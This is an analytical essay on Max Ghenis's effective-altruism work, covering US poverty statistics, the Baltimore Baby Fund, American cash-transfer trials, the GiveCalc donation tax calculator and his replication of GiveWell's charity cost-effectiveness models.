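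The odds of success matter at least as much. If a $1 million campaign has a 1 in 20 chance of winning a reform that lasts five years, the reform must move about $216 million a year to reach even $54 per dollar spent. A microsimulation can estimate how much money a bill would move, but not whether the bill will pass or whether it would have passed without the campaign. It is unclear whether PolicyEngine ever built the chart.

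### The exchange with Laura Keen

The 2024 exchange was about whether effective altruists should look at American poverty at all. Keen conceded that a dollar does less good in the United States than abroad, but she argued that most American donors give mainly at home and would benefit from the same kind of advice. She also wanted to redirect some of the $600 billion a year that she said the country spends on antipoverty programs, only about a fifth of it as cash. She claimed that poverty in the United States causes over 180,000 deaths a year, ten times as many as homicide.

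Ghenis supported her aim but disputed her numbers. The study behind the claim estimated that 183,003 deaths in 2019 were associated with poverty, with a range of roughly 116,000 to 255,000, not that poverty caused them. Poverty can make people ill, but illness can also make people poor, so he expected the causal effect to be smaller. The study also counted people as poor if they had less than half the median income, so doubling everyone's income would leave the poverty rate unchanged.

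Keen used the same kind of measure to claim that the United States had the second-highest poverty rate of any wealthy country. Ghenis instead compared countries by their 10th percentile of income after taxes and benefits, and the United States ranked 9th of 35. He also pointed out that the country ranked 31st of 37 in how much its taxes and benefits reduce inequality, so he wasn't defending American policy.

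Keen had also written that over a quarter of Americans in deep poverty, whom she described as making less than $3,600 a year, were in no federal safety net program. Deep poverty means an income below half the poverty line. The line for one person was $15,060, so the correct figure was $7,530. Ghenis added that the enrollment data came from 2012 to 2014 and covered only six programs. The data were also partly circular, because two of the six programs pay cash that counts as income. That cash lifts some recipients out of deep poverty, so the people who remain are necessarily less likely to receive it. The same questions apply to his own claim that one in four poor Americans gets no support.

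The post now gives $7,530, with a note dated May 9 that acknowledges the error. Its heading still says that poverty causes the deaths.

Other readers also challenged Keen. She had written that 19.8 million Americans try to cover all their needs on $20 a day, and a critic objected that this left out much of the help they receive. Keen accepted that her phrasing was misleading or unclear. She defended her claim about child mortality, whose decline she had linked to the antipoverty programs of the 1960s. The critic had checked ten other rich countries and found a similar decline in all of them. Keen answered that American children still die at higher rates than children in those countries, which is true but doesn't show that the programs caused the decline.

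Keen also defended her claim that benefits paid through the tax system are ten times as efficient because they spend 1 percent on administration instead of 10. A reader noted that recipients get 99 cents of each dollar instead of 90, which is only 1.1 times as much. Keen replied that she had written "efficient", not "effective", and that 9 percent of such large programs is a lot of money, but the reader's ratio is the one that matters to recipients.

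### The Baltimore baby bonus

Ghenis didn't think cash for Americans would come close to GiveWell's standard. He wanted someone to estimate the cost-effectiveness of advocacy instead, and suggested the Baltimore Baby Bonus, a campaign to have the city pay new parents $1,000. He thought the campaign was plausibly cost-effective because it was lean and reducing poverty in infancy has high returns.

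A group of teachers started the campaign, which collected the 10,000 signatures needed for a public vote. The mayor and city council sued to stop it. In August 2024, Maryland's highest court kept the question off the ballot because the measure would have taken "all meaningful discretion" away from elected officials, according to ABC News' *Baltimore 'baby bonus' won't appear on ballots after court rules it unconstitutional*. The organizers then proposed a Baby Fund, which sets money aside for families with newborns but lets officials decide how to spend it.

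Voters approved the fund on November 3, 2026, with 70 percent in favor in the unofficial count. Williams (2026), in *Baltimore Baby Fund Approved to Help Families With Newborns*, reports that it should receive about $17 million in its first year, from existing property tax revenue. Parents may not receive any of this money as cash. Before the vote, Watson (2026), in *Voters to decide on ‘Baltimore Baby Fund’ this November*, reported that the help could also come as childcare subsidies or diapers.

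Ghenis's formula gives a rough estimate of the win's value. If the whole $17 million were taken from people on $200,000 and given as cash to people on $20,000, each year of the fund would do as much good as about $316,000 given through GiveDirectly at $294 a doubling. At GiveWell's newer estimate, the equivalent is $80,000 to $105,000. If the fund lasts ten years, a small campaign for it could well do more good than giving the campaign's budget to GiveDirectly. But the money comes out of the city's existing budget, so some of those who lose may be poor residents who rely on other services. The formula also leaves out any special value of money in infancy, which was Ghenis's reason for choosing this campaign.

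### What American cash trials have found

Recent evidence on cash in the United States is discouraging. The Argument's *Giving people money helped less than I thought it would* reviews several randomized trials:

- **Baby's First Years** gave low-income mothers $333 a month, and a control group $20. The larger payments had no effect on the mothers' health, the children's health or the children's development.
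- **Compton, California,** paid $500 a month for two years. Researchers found no significant effect on psychological well-being or food insecurity, and recipients' other income was $333 a month lower than the control group's.
- **OpenResearch** paid $1,000 a month for three years. Recipients worked less, and an early drop in stress soon faded.
- **Denver** gave homeless people $1,000 a month, and 44 percent of them found housing. So did 43 percent of those who received $50.

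These results make it harder to believe that poverty itself causes anything like 180,000 deaths a year, although a few years of payments can't undo a lifetime of poverty. They are less damaging to Ghenis's case against means-testing, because the best trials added cash while protecting recipients' other benefits, so they didn't test what happens when a government removes the phase-outs.

Sarah Miller, who worked on the OpenResearch trial, thinks the money did some good. She told The Argument that recipients' consumption went up, which economists often treat as a basic measure of well-being. One family buys a car and another takes a vacation, so the average across all families shows little. Ghenis's formula also counts higher consumption as the benefit, whatever happens to health.

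A forum commenter suggested that the effects might be too small to detect. The OpenResearch trial could rule out health improvements larger than about 0.025 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much people typically differ). In GiveDirectly's trials, doubling someone's income improves mental health by about 0.25 standard deviations. The commenter guessed that $1,000 a month raised the Americans' incomes by a third to a half. If well-being follows the logarithm of income, the effect should have been 0.10 to 0.15, large enough for the trial to detect easily. If the value of money falls faster, so that an extra dollar is worth about a third as much after income doubles instead of half as much, the predicted effect drops to 0.02 or 0.03, around the smallest the trial could detect.

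The commenter's inputs are rough, but this defense of American cash programs creates a problem for Ghenis, whose formula uses the logarithm. Under the logarithm, an extra dollar is worth about 38 times as much to a Rwandan living on $533 a year as to an American living on $20,000. With the faster decline, it is worth about 230 times as much, so advocacy in the United States would have to move roughly six times as much money as under the logarithm to match GiveDirectly.

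Cash around a birth may be an exception. Ghenis mentioned Rx Kids, a program in Flint, Michigan, alongside Baltimore. It offers every expectant mother $1,500 during pregnancy and $500 a month for the baby's first year. In September 2025, GiveDirectly, which helped launch the program, announced research linking the payments to healthier births and millions of dollars in healthcare savings. The payments total $7,500 per birth, compared with a single $1,000 payment in Baltimore's original proposal.

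## Two calculators: the cost of a donation and GiveWell's charity rankings

Ghenis's two calculators are for people who have already decided to donate, so their results don't depend on the odds that a law will pass. GiveCalc calculates what a gift costs the donor, and the GiveWell replication estimates how much good the gift would do at each of six charities.

### What a gift costs after tax

GiveCalc began at a hackathon in December 2022. Giving What We Can lets people who take its 10 percent pledge choose between income before and after tax. In *Web app implementing giving pledges based on net income*, Ghenis proposed a different pledge: giving whatever amount lowers the donor's net income by 10 percent. Calculating that amount requires a tax model because the gift changes the donor's tax bill. GiveCalc applies PolicyEngine's tax rules to the same household with and without the gift and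 compares the results.

When he launched the tool, Ghenis used the example of a California family with two children, $200,000 in income, and $15,000 in mortgage interest and property taxes.

- **No gift:** the family pays $46,105 in tax and keeps $153,895.
- **A gift of $20,000:** its tax falls by $3,136, so the gift really costs $16,864.
- **A gift of $17,854:** its net income falls by $15,390, or exactly 10 percent.

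GiveCalc also reports the "marginal giving discount", which is the tax saved on the next dollar of giving. For this family it is 31 cents. At that rate a $20,000 gift should save about $6,200, twice the actual figure, but most of the gift earns a much smaller discount. American taxpayers can subtract either a fixed standard deduction from their income or their itemized expenses, such as mortgage interest and donations. Ghenis doesn't show the steps, but the 2024 tax rules for a married couple reproduce his result to the dollar:

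1. The family's $15,000 of expenses already exceeds California's standard deduction, so the whole gift counts against state tax. At 9.3 percent, it saves $1,860.
2. The federal standard deduction was $29,200, so the first $14,200 of the gift saves no federal tax. The other $5,800 saves 22 percent, or $1,276.
3. The two savings add up to $3,136.

The discount is therefore about 9 cents per dollar up to $14,200 and 31 cents after that. A gift large enough to move the family into a lower tax bracket would reduce the discount.

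This jump is the reason for "bunching", or giving several years' donations at once. One commenter found the calculator "pretty depressing", because someone who earns $50,000 and gives $5,000 saves only $241. The commenter thought it best, on an income of about $100,000, to save up $60,000 and give it all in one year. Ghenis agreed that bunching can save a lot, especially for middle-income households, and by December 2025 the tool could compare tax years. His example then was a single Californian who earns $200,000 and pays $20,000 in mortgage interest. Giving $20,000 in each of 2025 and 2026 would save $11,236 in tax, while giving $40,000 in 2025 would save $12,517. The extra $1,281 lowers the net cost of the gifts by 4.5 percent.

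Other readers asked about shares that have risen in value. A donor who gives them away can usually deduct their full value and never pays capital gains tax on them. If the donor instead sold shares bought for $5,000 and now worth $20,000, the tax would be $2,250 at the 15 percent federal rate. GiveCalc leaves out this saving because it treats every gift as cash. Ghenis pointed out that it also applies the wrong limit, since donors can deduct cash gifts worth up to 60 percent of their income but appreciated assets worth only up to 30 percent. He offered to look into adding the comparison, but a year later he still listed appreciated assets among the inputs the tool lacked.

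The British version works differently because donors don't have to exceed a standard deduction to benefit from Gift Aid, the UK's tax relief for donations. If someone in England on £60,000 gives £1,000, the charity reclaims £250 from the government and the donor can claim back another £250. The charity then gets £1,250, and the gift costs the donor £750. The discount still varies with the size of the gift, partly because Child Benefit and the tax-free allowance shrink at high incomes, and a donation can restore some of both.

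A July 2025 law made the original California example out of date. Kraschel and York explain in *Changes to Charitable Giving Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* that from 2026 itemizers can't deduct gifts up to 0.5 percent of their income, which is the first $1,000 for this family. People who take the standard deduction can now deduct up to $1,000 of gifts each. The Congressional Research Service (2026), in *The 2/37ths Limitation on Itemized Deductions*, puts the 2026 standard deduction for couples at $32,200 and the cap on deductible state and local taxes at $40,400, up from $10,000 in 2024. The higher cap matters most here because, in Ghenis's 2024 figures, the family can't deduct its California income tax, roughly $9,000, on its federal return. With that deduction, a $20,000 gift in 2026 would save the family about $3,800.

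Ghenis's 2025 update covers the new law but misstates its limit on high earners' deductions. He describes an 80 percent limit, but the law reduces the deductions by 2/37ths, so a donor in the top bracket saves 35 cents per dollar instead of 37. He also attributes an 8 percent drop in his single donor's savings between 2025 and 2026 to inflation adjustments, but the new floor probably explains about half of the $478 drop, since losing a $1,000 deduction costs $240 at a 24 percent rate.

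A reader of the update worried that the tool encourages donors to think about their own finances instead of where a dollar helps most, and suggested adding estimates of impact. GiveCalc gives the same answer for any two charities with the same tax status. Most Americans also have little to optimize, because nearly 86 percent of taxpayers will take the standard deduction in 2026, according to Kraschel and York. Even for Ghenis's well-paid Californian, bunching stretches the money by less than 5 percent, while charities in his other calculator differ by as much as twentyfold.

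### From a grant to a multiple of the benchmark

GiveWell publishes its models as spreadsheets, some with dozens of sheets, so testing one assumption across several charities is slow. In Ghenis's version, moving one slider updates the results for all six charities. The version covers 51 combinations of charity and place, and its table shows each charity's best result.

| Charity | What it provides | Best location | Multiple of benchmark |
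|---|---|---|---|
| Helen Keller Intl | Vitamin A for young children | Niger | 79 |
| New Incentives | Small payments to parents who have their infants vaccinated | Sokoto, Nigeria | 39 |
| Deworm the World | Deworming pills for children | Kenya | 35 |
| Against Malaria Foundation | Bed nets | Guinea | 23 |
| Malaria Consortium | Preventive malaria drugs for children | Chad | 15 |
| GiveDirectly | Cash | Mozambique | 4 |

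Here is a simplified version of the calculation for Helen Keller in Niger. The $1 cost per child is hypothetical, and the other inputs are GiveWell's.

1. A grant of $1 million reaches 1 million children.
2. About 15 percent of them would have received vitamin A anyway, which leaves 850,000.
3. Without the supplements, 1.4 percent of those children, or 11,900, would die.
4. The supplements prevent 11.1 percent of these deaths, or about 1,320.
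5. GiveWell values preventing the death of a child under five at 116 units (consumption-doublings), for a total of about 153,000.
6. The same money would produce 3,350 units at the benchmark rate, so the program scores about 46.

GiveWell's actual cost per child, along with adjustments for matters such as how other funders react to a grant, brings the result to 79.

For GiveDirectly, most of the value comes from consumption instead. In GiveWell's model for Rwanda, $1 million reaches 3,323 people and raises their consumption by 76 percent in the first year, with smaller gains for nine more years. These gains are worth 5,736 units. Gains to neighbors add 3,630, fewer child deaths add 837 and other effects add 818. The total is about 11,000 units, or 3.3 times the benchmark.

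Cash ranks last mainly because it costs a lot per household and goes to people of every age. GiveWell calculated that, even if it fully accepted the large fall in child deaths found in Kenya, GiveDirectly would spend about $100,000 per life saved. GiveWell's top charities spend $3,000 to $5,500.

Ghenis built his simplified GiveDirectly model from an older spreadsheet and a blog post, and it assumes the same effects in all five countries. GiveWell's estimates are 3.8 for Malawi, 3.7 for Mozambique, 3.3 for Rwanda, 2.8 for Uganda and 2.6 for Kenya. His highest estimate is close to GiveWell's, but he ranks Mozambique ahead of Malawi. He also calls all six charities GiveWell top charities, though GiveWell (2025) listed models for only four under that heading, leaving out GiveDirectly and Deworm the World.

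GiveWell has lowered its bar for funding from 8 times the benchmark to 6 since November 2025, the date of the spreadsheets Ghenis copied, so GiveDirectly is now closer to qualifying for GiveWell's money. If GiveWell fully accepted the Kenyan study's estimate of the benefit to neighbors, GiveDirectly would score about 4 to 6, with its best countries near the bar.

### What the replication found

Ghenis checked 46 of his 51 results, all except GiveDirectly's, against GiveWell's November 2025 spreadsheets. The results for New Incentives and Deworm the World matched exactly, and the rest were within 0.001 percent. This is strong evidence that he copied the models correctly, but it doesn't test whether GiveWell's inputs are right. The spreadsheets are easy to misread. In his first attempt, for example, he used current malaria death rates for the Against Malaria Foundation instead of the rates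 that would apply without nets, which roughly halved the charity's score in some countries. A GiveWell researcher helped him find such mistakes before he published.

He also found that GiveWell's spreadsheets don't all use the same benchmark. One unit of the scale is worth 0.00333 units of value per dollar for the Against Malaria Foundation, 0.00335 for Malaria Consortium and Helen Keller, and 0.003 for GiveDirectly. The lower figure overstates GiveDirectly's value relative to the Against Malaria Foundation by about 11 percent, which is far too little to move it out of last place.

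Ghenis writes that most of the variation within a charity comes from the share of people who would get the service anyway. His figures support this for New Incentives. In Sokoto, 31.5 percent of infants would otherwise go unvaccinated, compared with 12 percent in Gombe, and the program scores about four times as high in Sokoto. But his figures don't support it for Helen Keller, where the share of children who would otherwise miss out ranges only from 60 percent in Côte d'Ivoire to 85 percent in Niger. That difference alone could make one country score at most 1.4 times as high as another, but the actual scores range from 6 to 79. Ghenis notes that Niger and Guinea have nearly equal shares, but Niger scores seven times as high because its costs are 70 percent lower, its child death rate is higher and the supplements prevent twice the proportion of deaths.

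His claim about moral weights has a similar problem. He reports that doubling the value of preventing an under-five death doubles the scores of the four charities that prevent child deaths, adds 3.4 percent to GiveDirectly's, and leaves the ranking unchanged. Those four do keep their order, but the Against Malaria Foundation would rise from 23 to 46 and overtake Deworm the World, whose score of 35 wouldn't change because it comes from higher earnings later in life. No plausible change in the weight would move GiveDirectly up the ranking, though. A donor would have to value a child's life at about a quarter of what GiveWell does to bring even Malaria Consortium in Chad down to GiveDirectly's level.

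Changing a program's cost can reorder the charities more easily, because it affects only that program's score. Doubling the cost per child of the Against Malaria Foundation's work in the Democratic Republic of the Congo halves its score from 14.6 to 7.3. That would have been below GiveWell's bar in November 2025, but it meets today's.

### Inputs that move together

A commenter who had worked in northern Nigeria pointed out that the inputs are less stable and less independent than they look. When outreach improved there, coverage rose, fewer families dropped out and supplies became more reliable at about the same time, and they all got worse together when clinics ran short of staff. Ghenis agreed that this was a limitation. His sliders change one input at a time, and the model treats each country or state as uniform.

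The difference can be large. Suppose better clinics in Sokoto cut the share of infants who would otherwise miss their vaccines from 31.5 to 21 percent, and also lower the death rate by a fifth. The first change alone would reduce the score by 33 percent, and the second alone by 20 percent. Together they would reduce it by 47 percent, and a model that treats them as independent would underestimate the probability of that outcome.

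Another reader said health economists already have a standard way to handle correlated inputs. They record how strongly each pair of inputs moves together in a covariance matrix Σ, and find a matrix L for which LLᵀ = Σ (a Cholesky decomposition). Multiplying L by a set of independent random numbers gives random inputs with the right correlations, and running the model thousands of times on these inputs gives a range of results. The Nigeria commenter liked the idea but doubted that anyone could fill in the matrix reliably, because the shifts are uneven and depend heavily on local conditions.

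GiveWell has faced the related criticism that the highest of many noisy estimates is probably too high, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. A table of each charity's best location is especially prone to it. In *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models*, GiveWell says it already handles most of the problem by adjusting key inputs skeptically, though not always consistently. It also says it uses its estimates mainly to decide whether a program clears the bar, not to rank the programs above it. A donor therefore shouldn't read much into the difference between 39 and 35.

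Ghenis takes GiveWell's adjustments as given and doesn't claim that the tool improves on its judgment. He writes that "the arithmetic was never the hard part". The tool lets outsiders test GiveWell's judgments and build on the code. The head of Fortify Health, a nutrition charity, asked him to include its program. He invited the charity to write the module itself, and it has started. The module can use GiveWell's inputs because GiveWell has already analyzed the program. A charity that GiveWell hasn't studied would have to choose its own inputs.
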